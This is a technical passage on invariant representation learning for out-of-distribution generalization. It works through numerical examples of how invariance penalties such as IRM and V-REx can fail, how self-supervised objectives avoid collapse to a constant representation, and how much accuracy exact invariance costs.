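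Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a stronger result for linear classifiers. In their setting, there is a classifier that ignores the spurious feature and still separates the training data perfectly. But when the data have enough dimensions, no learning rule that requires perfect separation with a margin can reliably find it. With at least 99% probability, such a rule returns a classifier that relies so heavily on the spurious feature that its worst-case error is at least 50%.

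They simulated this with 800 examples from one environment, where the spurious feature was informative, and 100 from another, where it was not. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and other invariance methods did better than ERM. As the dimension grew, the invariance methods all fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM.

The method that worked applies the constraint to fresh data. It trains one classifier per environment on half the examples, then uses the other half to find a combination of the two classifiers that satisfies the constraint. The second step chooses only two coefficients, so it cannot memorize the data.

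This failure can have causes other than fitting every example. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) considers classes separated by a gap. Because of the gap, a classifier can put a small weight on a spurious feature without changing any of its training predictions, so it remains optimal in every training environment. In a new environment, a large enough value of that feature can still change the prediction.

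### Matching features one at a time

In high dimensions, comparing one feature at a time is easier than comparing whole feature distributions. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with two features of variance 1 and equally common labels, +1 and −1. The class means are (4, 4) and (−4, −4) in the first environment, and (4, −4) and (−4, 4) in the second.

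Taken separately, each feature has the same distribution in both environments, centred on 4 half the time and on −4 the other half. A score that compares the environments one feature at a time is therefore zero. But the joint distribution of the features differs, because their signs nearly always agree in the first environment and disagree in the second. A predictor trained in the first environment could rely on the sign of the second feature, which would make it almost always right there but almost always wrong in the second environment.

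The example works only if we pool the labels. Among examples labelled +1, the second feature averages 4 in one environment and −4 in the other, so a class-conditional comparison would reveal the change. Ye and colleagues measure variation within classes, so their example does not quite show what they intend.

Suppose instead that each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the first environment, the two features agree when the label is +1 and disagree when it is −1. In the second environment, this is reversed. Within every class and environment, each feature alone is then equally likely to be +1 or −1, so even the class-conditional score is zero for each feature. But the product of the two features equals the label in the first environment and its opposite in the second.

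Ye and colleagues solve this by measuring the variation of every weighted sum of the features and taking the largest variation. This detects the change in the Gaussian example, where the sum of the two features is near 8 or −8 in the first environment and near 0 in the second. It also detects the change in the coin example, where the sum for the label +1 is 2 or −2 in one environment and always 0 in the other.

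### Perfect alignment with the classes swapped

Matching the joint distribution of all the features is not enough either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* shows this with a single input x. In the source, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −½. In the target, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 3/2. Predicting 1 if x is between −½ and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, is correct in both domains.

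Now align the two environments by adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs. The resulting feature Z is uniform between 0 and 1 in both, so every distance between the feature distributions is zero. But the label is 1 for Z above ½ in the source and for Z below ½ in the target. Whatever a predictor answers for a given Z, it is right in one environment and wrong in the other. So for every predictor,

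source error + target error = 1.

A predictor that is never wrong in the source is always wrong in the target, and one that is wrong 10% of the time in the source is wrong 90% of the time in the target. A constant predictor is wrong half the time in both, so it has the lowest worst-case error in this example.

Mapping each target input to 2 − x instead of x − 1 aligns the classes correctly. Z is still uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 for Z above ½ in both environments. This version has the same invariance score and source error as the swapped one, but its target error is 0 instead of 1. Class-conditional distances would distinguish the two, but computing them requires target labels.

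The paper uses the example to explain a well-known upper bound on target error. The bound is the sum of the source error, a distance between the environments, and the lowest total error a single predictor could achieve across both. Alignment reduces the distance, but in this case it raises the lowest total error from 0 to 1. Measuring the lowest total error requires target labels.

### The linear version of IRM

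IRMv1 approximates a version of IRM in which the final predictor can only multiply the representation by a number. In the first two-bit example, this linear version gave the same predictor as full IRM. Kamath and colleagues get a different result by changing the error rates. Shape now differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour differs from it 20% and 25% of the time in the training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment.

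Consider predictors that multiply the shape bit by a when shape and colour agree, and by b when they disagree. If colour is wrong with probability β, the slope in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are linear in β. If the equation holds for two values of β, it therefore holds for all of them, and this requires

(a − b)(0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0.

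One possibility is a = b, which gives the constant 0 and the truly invariant predictor, 0.8 times the shape. The other is a + b = 1.25, which gives two predictors that use colour, with a and b equal to 0.956 and 0.294 in either order. Linear IRM selects whichever of the four has the lowest training loss.

| Predictor | a | b | Loss, colour wrong 20% (training) | Loss, colour wrong 25% (training) | Loss, colour wrong 90% (test) |
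|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM depends on colour even more than ERM does. It passes because the slope is averaged over all examples, which lets two errors cancel. When colour is wrong 20% of the time, the ideal values are a = 0.946 and b = 0.385, and the model is slightly overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they disagree. The model would fail full IRM, which checks each output separately, because the ideal values change to 0.929 and 0.5 in the other training environment.

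Adding environments does not help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. The same four predictors pass, and linear IRM still picks the same one. The failure was milder in neural networks. On images with these error rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. Choosing a model by its training objective gave a loss close to that of the constant, whichever method was used.

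All three predictors that use the shape give the same yes-or-no answers, because a and b are both positive. Each is right 90% of the time, in training and in the test. They differ only in their confidence, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the failure. Choosing by training loss selects the wrong model.

V-REx does detect it, because the risks of the linear IRM predictor differ slightly between the training environments (0.151 and 0.167). *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) finds that V-REx reaches the truly invariant predictor here as its penalty grows. The paper's own method, which equalizes the correlation between prediction and label, also reaches it.

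But V-REx can also favour the wrong feature, as it did in the regression where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. A predictor c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ has a squared-error risk there of

(1 − c₁ − c₂)²σ₁² + (1 − c₂)²σ_Y² + c₂²σ₂²,

where σ₁² is the variance of X₁, and σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise in Y and X₂. If only σ_Y² differs between environments, the risk is equal only when c₂ = 1, and it is then lowest at c₁ = 0, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out. If σ_Y² and σ₂² vary independently, no choice of coefficients equalizes the risk.

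### What a check of accuracy catches

Checking accuracy in the training environments reveals the constant and random outputs, because neither contains information about the label. When the classes are balanced, both are right only half the time.

The same check does not expose the other failures, and the failing models often do better on it. In the first two-bit example, the ERM model with shrunken features is right 85% of the time in training, against 75% for a model that uses only shape. Held-out examples from the training environments can reveal memorization, but not a spurious feature that predicts equally well on them. A different invariance score would catch some of these models, but a model that uses the sum of two spurious features passes every invariance score until someone adds another environment.

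| Representation or model | Invariance score it passes | What would detect it | Accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | Distances between feature distributions | IRMv1 penalty, or accuracy | Chance |
| Shrunken features | IRM penalty if w is free to grow | Domain classifier, if the features differ between environments | Unchanged by shrinking |
| Features that reveal the environment | Same mean label given Z | Domain classifier | Can be the highest available |
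| Rare exceptions outside the balls | IRMv1 penalty, almost exactly | An exponentially large sample, or a distant environment | Almost the same as the invariant predictor |
| Sum of two spurious features | All scores that compare the two environments | Another environment | 99.8%, against 84% for the invariant feature |
| Zero training loss | IRMv1 and V-REx on the training examples | The same scores on fresh examples, in some cases | Perfect on the training examples |
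| Features matched one at a time | Distances for single features | Distances for all features jointly | Almost perfect in the first environment |
| Classes swapped | Distances between feature distributions | Class-conditional distances, with target labels | Perfect in the source |
| Linear IRM | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx, or the mean label for each output | 90%, the same as the invariant predictor |

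## How training objectives keep a representation informative

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the constant 0 and the shape predictor tied on every invariance score and differed only in their training loss. A training objective that avoids the constant therefore has to include that loss. It can minimize the loss among only the models that are invariant, or it can minimize the sum of the loss and an invariance penalty. The two approaches give similar results when some useful feature is exactly invariant, but they can differ greatly when none is.

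### Constraint or penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues define IRM as a constrained problem. Writing w∘g for the model that applies the representation g and then the predictor w, IRM has to

minimize R¹(w∘g) + … + Rᵐ(w∘g) over g and w,

on the condition that no other final predictor on top of g has a lower risk than w in any training environment.

A constant often meets the invariance condition, in which case only the sum of risks penalizes it. Any other model that meets the condition with a lower total risk is chosen over the constant, however small the difference. But if no informative model meets the condition exactly, the constant is chosen. This is why IRM with a linear final predictor returned the constant 0 when Kamath and colleagues varied the shape's error rate slightly between environments.

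Most practical methods use a penalty instead. IRMv1 minimizes, over the whole model Φ,

R¹(Φ) + … + Rᵐ(Φ) + λ · (sum over environments of the squared slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1).

V-REx has the same form but uses β times the variance of the risks as its penalty. Domain-adversarial training subtracts the loss of its domain classifier, d:

label loss of w∘g − λ · (domain loss of d∘g).

Training adjusts g and w to make this last expression small, and d to make it large. In all three objectives, only the ordinary prediction loss favours an informative model over a constant one. When the other terms have zero weight, each objective reduces to ERM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that as β goes to infinity, V-REx focuses entirely on making the risks equal.

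The weight works like an exchange rate, and for domain-adversarial training we can calculate it. If both classifiers are ideal and use the cross-entropy loss, the label loss is the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know Z, and the domain loss is the remaining uncertainty about the environment E. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the representation, the objective is

λ · I(Z; E) − I(Z; Y).

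A constant representation has no information about Y or E, so its value under the objective I(Z; Y) − λ · I(Z; E) is zero. Another representation scores higher only if I(Z; Y) is greater than λ · I(Z; E).

Suppose the medical reading agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time in two hospitals, one where half the patients are sick and one where 90% are. If each hospital contributes the same number of patients, the reading carries 0.316 nats of information about the diagnosis and 0.059 nats about the hospital. A constant representation therefore scores better than the reading once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 5.4, even though the reading is equally reliable in both hospitals.

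### When a large weight leads to collapse

The same comparison works for any penalty P that is never negative. Let R(f) be the average risk of a model f, and R₀ the risk of the best constant with zero penalty. Then f beats the constant if

R(f) + β · P(f) < R₀.

Suppose training minimizes R(f) + βP(f), where R(f) is the model's risk and P(f) is its invariance penalty. A constant representation has risk R₀ and zero penalty. An informative model with zero penalty and risk below R₀ has a lower objective than the constant at every β. If P(f) is positive, the constant has the lower objective once β exceeds (R₀ − R(f)) / P(f). When every informative feature varies a little between environments, each informative model does worse than the constant once β is large enough. At any given β, however, a weaker version of the model may still do better than the constant, so the collapse can be gradual.

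Suppose the label is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the only useful feature, X₁, has the wrong sign 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. The model predicts c·X₁, and the loss is half the squared error. The average of X₁Y is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first environment and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the second, so the risks are

R¹ = ½(1 − 1.2c + c²) and R² = ½(1 − 0.8c + c²).

Their mean is ½(1 − c + c²). They differ by 0.2c, so each is 0.1c from the mean and their variance is 0.01c². If we minimize the mean risk plus β times the variance, the objective is

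½(1 − c + c²) + 0.01βc².

Its slope is zero when c − 0.5 + 0.02βc = 0, which gives

c = 0.5 / (1 + 0.02β).

The published V-REx objective adds the risks instead of averaging them, so with two environments β must be twice as large to give the same result as the averaged version.

| β | c | Risk where X₁ is wrong 20% | Risk where X₁ is wrong 30% | Variance of the risks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
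| 0 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.0025 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.381 | 0.431 | 0.0006 | 75% |
| 450 | 0.05 | 0.471 | 0.481 | 0.00003 | 75% |
| Limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

Initially, the penalty mostly raises risk in the environment where the model did better. Increasing β from 0 to 50 adds 0.056 to the lower risk and 0.006 to the higher one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls this effect counterintuitive but argues that good generalization can require it. On Colored MNIST, for example, it pushes the model away from colour. But the model here has no other feature to use, so the penalty only makes it less confident.

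No finite β makes c exactly zero. A small c reduces the risk in proportion to c but adds a penalty in proportion to c², so the objective is always lowest at some positive c. The predictions therefore keep the same sign and accuracy does not change, so tracking accuracy alone would not reveal that the model's confidence falls by nine-tenths between β = 0 and β = 450.

In a real network, the output also contains errors unrelated to X₁, for instance because optimization stops early. If these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, they almost never change the output's sign when c is 0.25. When c is 0.05, they change it 16% of the time, and average accuracy falls to 67%. Sampling error in the average of X₁Y is less of a problem, because a larger β shrinks its effect in the same proportion as c.

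If X₁ were wrong 25% of the time in both environments, the variance would be zero for every c, and the best c would stay at 0.5 for any penalty weight β. Even a weak feature can prevent collapse if it is exactly invariant. If the original example also had a feature X₃ that was wrong 40% of the time in both environments, with errors independent of those in X₁, the best linear model without a penalty would be about 0.48·X₁ + 0.15·X₃, and its sign would always follow X₁. As β grows, the coefficient of X₁ goes to zero and that of X₃ approaches 0.2. The two coefficients are equal at β ≈ 81. Above that, the model's sign follows X₃, and average accuracy drops from 75% to 60%.

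The model then has a mean risk of nearly 0.48, barely better than the constant's 0.5. The exchange is worthwhile only if X₁ becomes unreliable enough in new environments. If X₁ is never wrong more than 30% of the time, the penalty has replaced a good feature with a poor one.

### Why the starting point matters

With the IRMv1 penalty, the collapse in this example is sudden. For the model c·X₁, the slope that IRMv1 squares is c(c − 0.6) in the first environment and c(c − 0.4) in the second. The average squared slope is

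c² · ((c − 0.5)² + 0.01).

This penalty is zero at c = 0, rises to a local maximum at c = 0.27, and falls to a local minimum of about 0.0024 near c = 0.48. When λ is below about 50, the total of risk and penalty is lowest near c = 0.48. When λ rises above that, the best c jumps to about 0.02.

But c = 0.48 remains a local minimum however large λ becomes, so gradient descent can end at either value. A new network with small weights produces outputs near zero, which puts it on the constant's side of the maximum between the two values. With a large λ, training would push it further towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that their objective is not convex and that its results depend on the initialization.

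A warm-up schedule deals with this by training with little or no penalty at first and raising the penalty weight later. In the example, ERM brings the model to c = 0.5, and the penalty then moves it to 0.48 instead of zero. Warm-up does not change the final objective or its global minimum, so it works here only because gradient descent does not reach that minimum.

ERM is a less helpful starting point when a spurious feature predicts the label better than the invariant one. On Colored MNIST, a long warm-up produces a network that relies on colour and may have learned little about shape, while a short one may leave the network with no useful features. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou varied the number of warm-up epochs for nine penalized methods and found that test performance depended heavily on that number. They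 describe the penalties as either too strong to optimize reliably or too weak to be effective.

One solution is to build a wider set of features before applying any penalty. Training proceeds in rounds, each of which prevents the network from relying on features found in earlier rounds. A single network then learns to reproduce the outputs from all the rounds, so its representation contains the features from each. On Colored MNIST, the representation includes both colour and shape, so training with the penalty can select between them. Six methods performed better and were easier to tune when they started from such representations. The approach cannot supply an invariant feature if the data contain none, and it does not change which model has the lowest total loss.

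*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), by Chen and colleagues, attributes part of the difficulty to adding the risk and the penalty together, and instead treats them as two separate objectives. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model improves on one objective without being worse on the other. Minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives can miss whole stretches of this front.

The example with c·X₁ has such a stretch. At c = 0.1, the average risk is 0.455 and the IRMv1 penalty is 0.0017, and no other multiple of X₁ is better on both. But no λ makes 0.1 the best choice. When λ is below about 50, a c near 0.48 has a lower total, and when λ is higher, a c below about 0.02 does. The same is true of every c between about 0.02 and 0.13.

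Chen and colleagues also show that the desired model may not be on the Pareto front. In the example where linear IRM relied on colour, the truly invariant predictor had a worse training loss and no better IRMv1 penalty, so no way of balancing the two would have selected it. Adding the variance of the risks as a third objective solves this by distinguishing the two predictors.

Their method combines the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties and adjusts the weights during training to move towards a chosen balance. The choice of balance still matters because both penalties are zero for a constant representation with equal risk in every environment.

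### Compression with a limit on risk

Some problems have too many invariant predictors. When there is a gap between the classes, for example, classifiers that use a spurious feature can meet IRM's condition. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes choosing the invariant predictor whose output has the lowest entropy, on the grounds that an unnecessary feature adds entropy. The method, IB-IRM, is named after the information bottleneck, the principle of compressing the input as far as possible while keeping what is relevant to the label.

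Suppose a fair, invariant bit determines the label exactly, and a spurious bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both has an entropy of 1.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for keeping either alone and 0 for a constant. Minimizing entropy alone would therefore select the constant. Among the representations that allow perfect predictions, the one with the lowest entropy keeps only the invariant bit.

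IB-IRM therefore puts the accuracy requirement first. It has to

minimize the entropy of the model's output,

on the condition that the average training risk is at most r and that the model also meets IRM's condition. The paper proves that this works for certain linear problems if r is set correctly. In classification with a fraction q of the labels flipped at random, r equals q, the lowest error rate a classifier can reach. In regression, r must be greater than the variance of the noise and no greater than the variance of the label.

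If the label averages zero in every environment, always predicting zero has a risk equal to the label's variance. If r equaled that variance, the constant would qualify and would have the lowest entropy, so r has to be strictly lower to rule it out.

The invariance condition is still necessary. In the paper's example, two independent invariant bits together determine the label, apart from some noise, but a single spurious bit matches the label more often. Compression alone would select the spurious bit, because it has one bit of entropy and the invariant pair has two.

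In practice, the method drops the strict limit on risk and minimizes a weighted sum:

risk + λ · (IRMv1 penalty) + γ · (variance of the output),

which it adds up over the environments. Variance replaces entropy because it is easier to compute, and because a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance, so a small variance keeps the entropy small. But without the limit on risk, compression can again push the model towards a constant. For c·X₁, the variance is c². Leaving out the IRMv1 penalty, the best coefficient in the example is

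c = 0.5 / (1 + 2γ).

At γ = 4.5, c is 0.05, the same as with V-REx at β = 450. But the variance term shrinks every feature, while V-REx does not shrink a feature that is exactly invariant.

The 2021 experiments had mixed results. On a synthetic classification problem in which the invariant features determine the label, IRM had an error rate of 45% with three training environments, and IB-IRM reduced it to zero. With six environments, IB-IRM had an error rate of 43%, while ERM with the same compression term but no invariance penalty had an error rate of 2%. Compression therefore helped on this problem, but adding the IRMv1 penalty could cancel most of the benefit.

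### Agreement without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a representation on unlabelled data, so no prediction risk penalizes a constant representation. A common method makes two altered copies, or views, of each image and minimizes the distance between their representations. A constant representation always makes this distance zero.

Adding another task does not necessarily keep a representation informative. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) prove that a constant representation still minimizes the combined objective when training also includes predicting the features of hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. If every part has the same features, a predictor that always returns those features makes no errors.

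*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three families of methods by how they prevent collapse. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, compare each picture with others. Methods such as VICReg and Barlow Twins control the variance or covariance of the features. BYOL and SimSiam do neither and rely on an asymmetry between the two views during training.

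A contrastive loss rewards a model for telling a picture's other view apart from views of different pictures, known as negatives. For a representation z whose other view is z⁺, a typical form is

−log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ) ],

where the sum covers z⁺ and all the negatives, s is the cosine similarity and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. If the representation is constant, every similarity is 1 and the loss is log K for K candidates, which is the result of guessing at random. With 256 candidates, that is about 5.5. A representation that separates the pictures has a lower loss, so the constant is no longer a minimum.

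However, this protection weakens near collapse. Cosine similarity is at its maximum when two vectors point the same way, so its slope there is zero, and the force separating two pictures' representations fades as they become alike. Giakoumoglou and colleagues call this resistance self-limiting. In their tests with a small network on the STL-10 image collection, a linear classifier reached 51.6% accuracy on features trained with negatives alone and 55.0% when training also included an explicit penalty against collapse. Negatives alone still prevented complete collapse, and a 3.4-point difference at one small scale is limited evidence that an added penalty is necessary in other settings.

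### A floor under the variance

VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization, penalizes a lack of variation directly. For each of the d features, it measures how far the standard deviation in a batch of examples falls short of a floor. With the floor at 1, the variance penalty is the average over the features of

max(0, 1 − √(Var(Zⱼ) + ε)),

where ε is a small number that keeps the gradient from becoming infinite at zero variance. A separate covariance penalty discourages features from duplicating one another.

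It would be natural to assume that any positive weight on the variance penalty rules out a constant. Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, a paper on robot control, proves that this is not so. A constant has no prediction error and no covariance, and its variance penalty is 1 − √ε. With a weight of λᵥ, its total loss is therefore

λᵥ · (1 − √ε).

A constant representation is optimal unless another representation has a lower total loss. In Lee's experiments, λᵥ is 25 and ε is 0.0001, so the constant representation's total loss is 24.75.

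A single feature shows how large the weight has to be. Let its standard deviation be s, and let the average squared disagreement between two views be k·s². If the views always agree, k is 0, and if they are unrelated, k is 2. Writing u for √(s² + ε), the objective is

k(u² − ε) + λᵥ(1 − u).

For a small enough λᵥ, this is lowest at u = λᵥ/(2k). But u cannot be less than √ε, its value when the feature is constant, so the constant is the best solution when λᵥ is at most 2k√ε, or 0.02k with Lee's ε. In Lee's model, this threshold is 256 times higher, at 5.12k, because the model adds the prediction errors of 256 features but averages their variance penalties. Since a predictor can always return the feature's average, k is at most 1, and the threshold is at most 5.12. A weight of 25 is therefore enough to keep the constant from being the best solution, as long as the network can represent a feature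 that varies.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues make the stronger claim that an explicit penalty with any positive weight prevents a collapsed representation from being a fixed point of training. Lee's form of the variance penalty does not prevent this. When the representation is exactly constant, the slopes of √(Var(Zⱼ) + ε) and of the disagreement are both zero, so gradient descent that started there would stay there. Above the threshold this hardly matters in practice, because even a tiny variation would grow.

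The penalties must also prevent partial collapse, in which the features vary but many carry the same information. Lee proves that if the variance and covariance penalties are both zero, the features in a batch vary in all d dimensions. Both can be zero only if the batch has more examples than features. Lee trained with 64 examples per batch and 256 features, so the two penalties could never both reach zero.

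A representation can avoid both kinds of collapse and still be useless for a given task. For example, a feature that records only the hospital's logo satisfies the variance floor because it varies across patients, and it is identical between views that preserve the logo. But it does not help identify which patients within a hospital are sick. Labels would show this, because the prediction loss would stay high within each hospital.

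Other penalties add a task that a constant representation cannot perform. *DRIFT* (Ameta, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector of AI-generated images using only real photographs. The training loss includes the error in reconstructing each photograph from its features. If the features were constant, every reconstruction would be the same picture, which could not match a varied collection of photographs.

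They also divide the features into a robust set, which should change little under mild blurring or compression, and a fragile set, which should change more under heavy editing. If D_R and D_F are the average changes in the two sets, the loss includes

max(0, D_R + margin − D_F).

For a constant representation, both changes are zero, so this term equals the margin, which is positive. As with VICReg, the term protects against a constant only if the weights make the total loss higher for a constant than for a representation that preserves some detail.

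### Slow teachers and blocked gradients

Some methods make collapse less likely by changing how training proceeds instead of adding a term to the loss. One such method compares the network's output with that of a teacher, a second network whose weights are a running average of the first network's past weights. Ameta and colleagues use a teacher alongside other safeguards and argue that it prevents instant collapse because the average takes time to change.

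A teacher network only slows collapse down. Using a simplified description of training, Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove that if the main network converges, the teacher converges to the same weights, so a collapsed network ends up with a collapsed teacher. A teacher can still be useful, since in their experiments it slightly improved accuracy when an explicit penalty already prevented collapse.

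BYOL and SimSiam also use a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two representations as a fixed target during each update. The other representation passes through an additional layer and moves towards that target. The stop-gradient changes the path that training takes but not the value of the loss, so a constant representation still has a loss of zero.

In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) study a classification problem in which the labels also have learned representations. An ordinary classifier has fixed targets for its classes, so mapping every sample to one point would leave a large loss. If the targets can also move, the model can map all samples and labels to a single point with zero loss.

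One model represents each sample and each label as a point, without a network, and minimizes the squared distances between matching points. If every sample belongs to exactly one class, the classes do not affect each other. Each class contracts to its own point, and these points generally stay apart because they started apart. A constant representation would also have zero loss, but minimizing the loss does not move the classes towards it.

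This changes if a fraction r of the samples match every label, as ambiguous or mislabelled examples might. At equilibrium, the ordinary samples are at the point vᵢ of their own label, and the ambiguous ones are at the average v̄ of all the labels. Each label is at the average of its samples, so

vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r·v̄.

For any r above zero, this gives vᵢ = v̄ for every class, which is complete collapse. A few inconsistent samples are enough to cause it, because each one pulls all the labels towards it and nothing in the loss pushes the labels apart.

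With many samples per class, the samples approach their labels at a rate set by the learning rate, while the classes collapse toward each other at that rate multiplied by the fraction of samples that are ambiguous. If 5% are ambiguous, the collapse is about twenty times slower. Accuracy therefore rises quickly and declines later. Yao and colleagues observed this pattern in the training accuracy of networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss kept falling while accuracy declined, so monitoring the loss alone would have missed the problem. Stopping early would have avoided much of the decline.

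Adding a linear layer W, which transforms one point before it is compared with the other, does not stop the classes from collapsing unless there is also a stop-gradient. Without one, the classes could stay apart only if a certain matrix stretched some direction by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is greater than 1, but the equations never allow a factor above 1. The stop-gradient removes the terms that impose this limit, so equilibria exist in which the classes differ along directions where applying W twice multiplies vectors by 1 − r.

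On MNIST, the stop-gradient kept training accuracy high for 200 epochs, and the smallest distance between two labels levelled off above zero. Without the stop-gradient, that distance kept shrinking. This was a single run, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the representation could still collapse occasionally, especially in much longer training. A stop-gradient makes other outcomes possible, but a constant representation is still an equilibrium with the lowest possible loss.

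## How much accuracy exact invariance costs

A good training objective can steer a model away from a constant representation, but it cannot preserve information that exact invariance rules out. If sick patients are more common in one hospital than in another, a correct diagnosis is a clue to which hospital the patient came from. A representation that reveals nothing about the hospital therefore cannot determine the correct diagnosis for every patient. How much diagnostic information it must lose depends on the data, not the training method, and in some cases we can calculate the loss exactly.

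### The information plane

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots every representation Z of an input X as a point in a plane. The horizontal coordinate is I(Z; Y), the information Z contains about the label Y, and the vertical coordinate is I(Z; E), the information Z contains about the environment E. Both are measured in bits, and a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit.

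Suppose the label and the environment each have two possible values, and the input determines both. A constant representation is at the bottom left of the plane, (0, 0). The full input, Z = X, is at the top right, (H(Y), H(E)), where H is the entropy. The ideal representation would be at the bottom right, (H(Y), 0), because it would keep all the information about the label and none about the environment. We can always reach the first two corners, but whether we can reach the third depends on how the label and the environment are related.

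The attainable region is convex: if two points are attainable, so is every point on the line between them. To get such a point, we toss a coin that lands heads with probability u, use the representation Z₀ for heads and Z₁ for tails, and include the result of the toss in the output. The toss contains no information about the label, so the combined output has

I(Z; Y) = u · I(Z₀; Y) + (1 − u) · I(Z₁; Y),

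and the same formula holds for the environment. The output has to include the coin. If Z₀ is the label and Z₁ is its opposite, each contains everything about the label, but an even mixture of the two without the coin contains nothing.

We can therefore reach every point on the diagonal between the constant and the full input by passing on the full input some of the time and a constant otherwise. Passing on the full input half the time halves the information about both the environment and the label. A method that also halves both is no better than this random mixing on these two measures.

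### What an invariant representation can keep

Let Δ be the difference in label rates between the environments:

Δ = |P(Y = 1 | E = 0) − P(Y = 1 | E = 1)|.

Zhao and colleagues prove that among representations with no information about the environment,

max I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − Δ · H(E).

They also prove that among representations that keep everything about the label,

min I(Z; E) = I(E; Y).

The second result holds because any representation that determines the label contains at least as much information about the environment as the label does, and Z = Y contains exactly that much.

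Suppose two hospitals, North and South, have the same number of patients, and 70% of patients are sick in North and 30% in South. Half of all patients are then sick, so H(Y) and H(E) are both 1 bit, and Δ is 0.4. An invariant representation can keep at most 0.6 bits about the diagnosis. A representation that keeps the full bit leaks at least 0.12 bits about the hospital, because 70% of sick patients are in North.

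A representation with three values reaches the limit of 0.6 bits.

| Value of Z | Share of North's patients | Share of South's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Surely sick | 30%, all sick | 30%, all sick |
| Surely healthy | 30%, all healthy | 30%, all healthy |
| Undecided | 40%, all sick | 40%, all healthy |

Each value of Z is equally common in both hospitals, so Z contains no information about the hospital. It reveals the diagnosis of 60% of patients and leaves the rest at even odds, which gives 0.6 bits of information about the diagnosis and an accuracy of 80%.

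To build this representation, we randomly pick four-sevenths of the sick patients in North and four-sevenths of the healthy patients in South and mark them undecided. The representation therefore has to use the patient's hospital to make its distribution the same in both hospitals, which is possible because the input determines the hospital. This satisfies marginal invariance, but it badly violates predictive and class-conditional invariance because the undecided patients are all sick in North and all healthy in South.

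No representation can do better. Among patients with a given value of Z, each hospital has some share who are sick. Because Z is independent of the hospital, these shares must average 0.7 in North and 0.3 in South. Splitting a value of Z into finer ones can only reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis, so in the best case every share is 0 or 1. Where the two hospitals have the same share, no uncertainty remains. Where they differ, the diagnosis is as uncertain as the hospital, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. Since the averages differ by 0.4, the shares must differ for at least 40% of patients.

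If Δ = 0, the trade-off disappears because the diagnosis contains no information about the hospital, so Z = Y is the ideal representation. Colored MNIST has Δ = 0 because its classes are balanced. If Δ = 1, everyone in one hospital is sick and everyone in the other is healthy. The label and the environment are then the same variable up to relabelling, and no invariant representation can predict better than a constant.

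The result that exact invariance doesn't reduce accuracy at Δ = 0 depends on the assumption that the input determines the label. If the only useful feature is a noisy reading whose distribution differs between hospitals for some other reason, removing that difference can still reduce accuracy.

The formula also averages over patients, which can hide harm to a small environment. If South had 1% of the patients, H(E) would be 0.08 bits and the loss only 0.03 bits. A classifier would call all undecided patients sick, which would be right for everyone in North but wrong for 40% of the patients in South.

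Counting errors separately in each hospital avoids this problem. If an invariant model labels the same share r of patients as sick in both hospitals, its error rate is at least |0.7 − r| in North and at least |r − 0.3| in South. Whatever the hospitals' sizes, these two error rates add up to at least 0.4, and in general to at least Δ.

### The last trace costs the most

Because the region is convex, we can reach any point on the straight line between the two limits, (0.6, 0) and (1, 0.12). We can also do better than the line by marking fewer patients as undecided and giving the others their correct diagnosis.

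| Undecided in each hospital | Bits about the label | Bits about the hospital | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.119 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.074 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.036 | 90% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.010 | 85% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0 | 80% |

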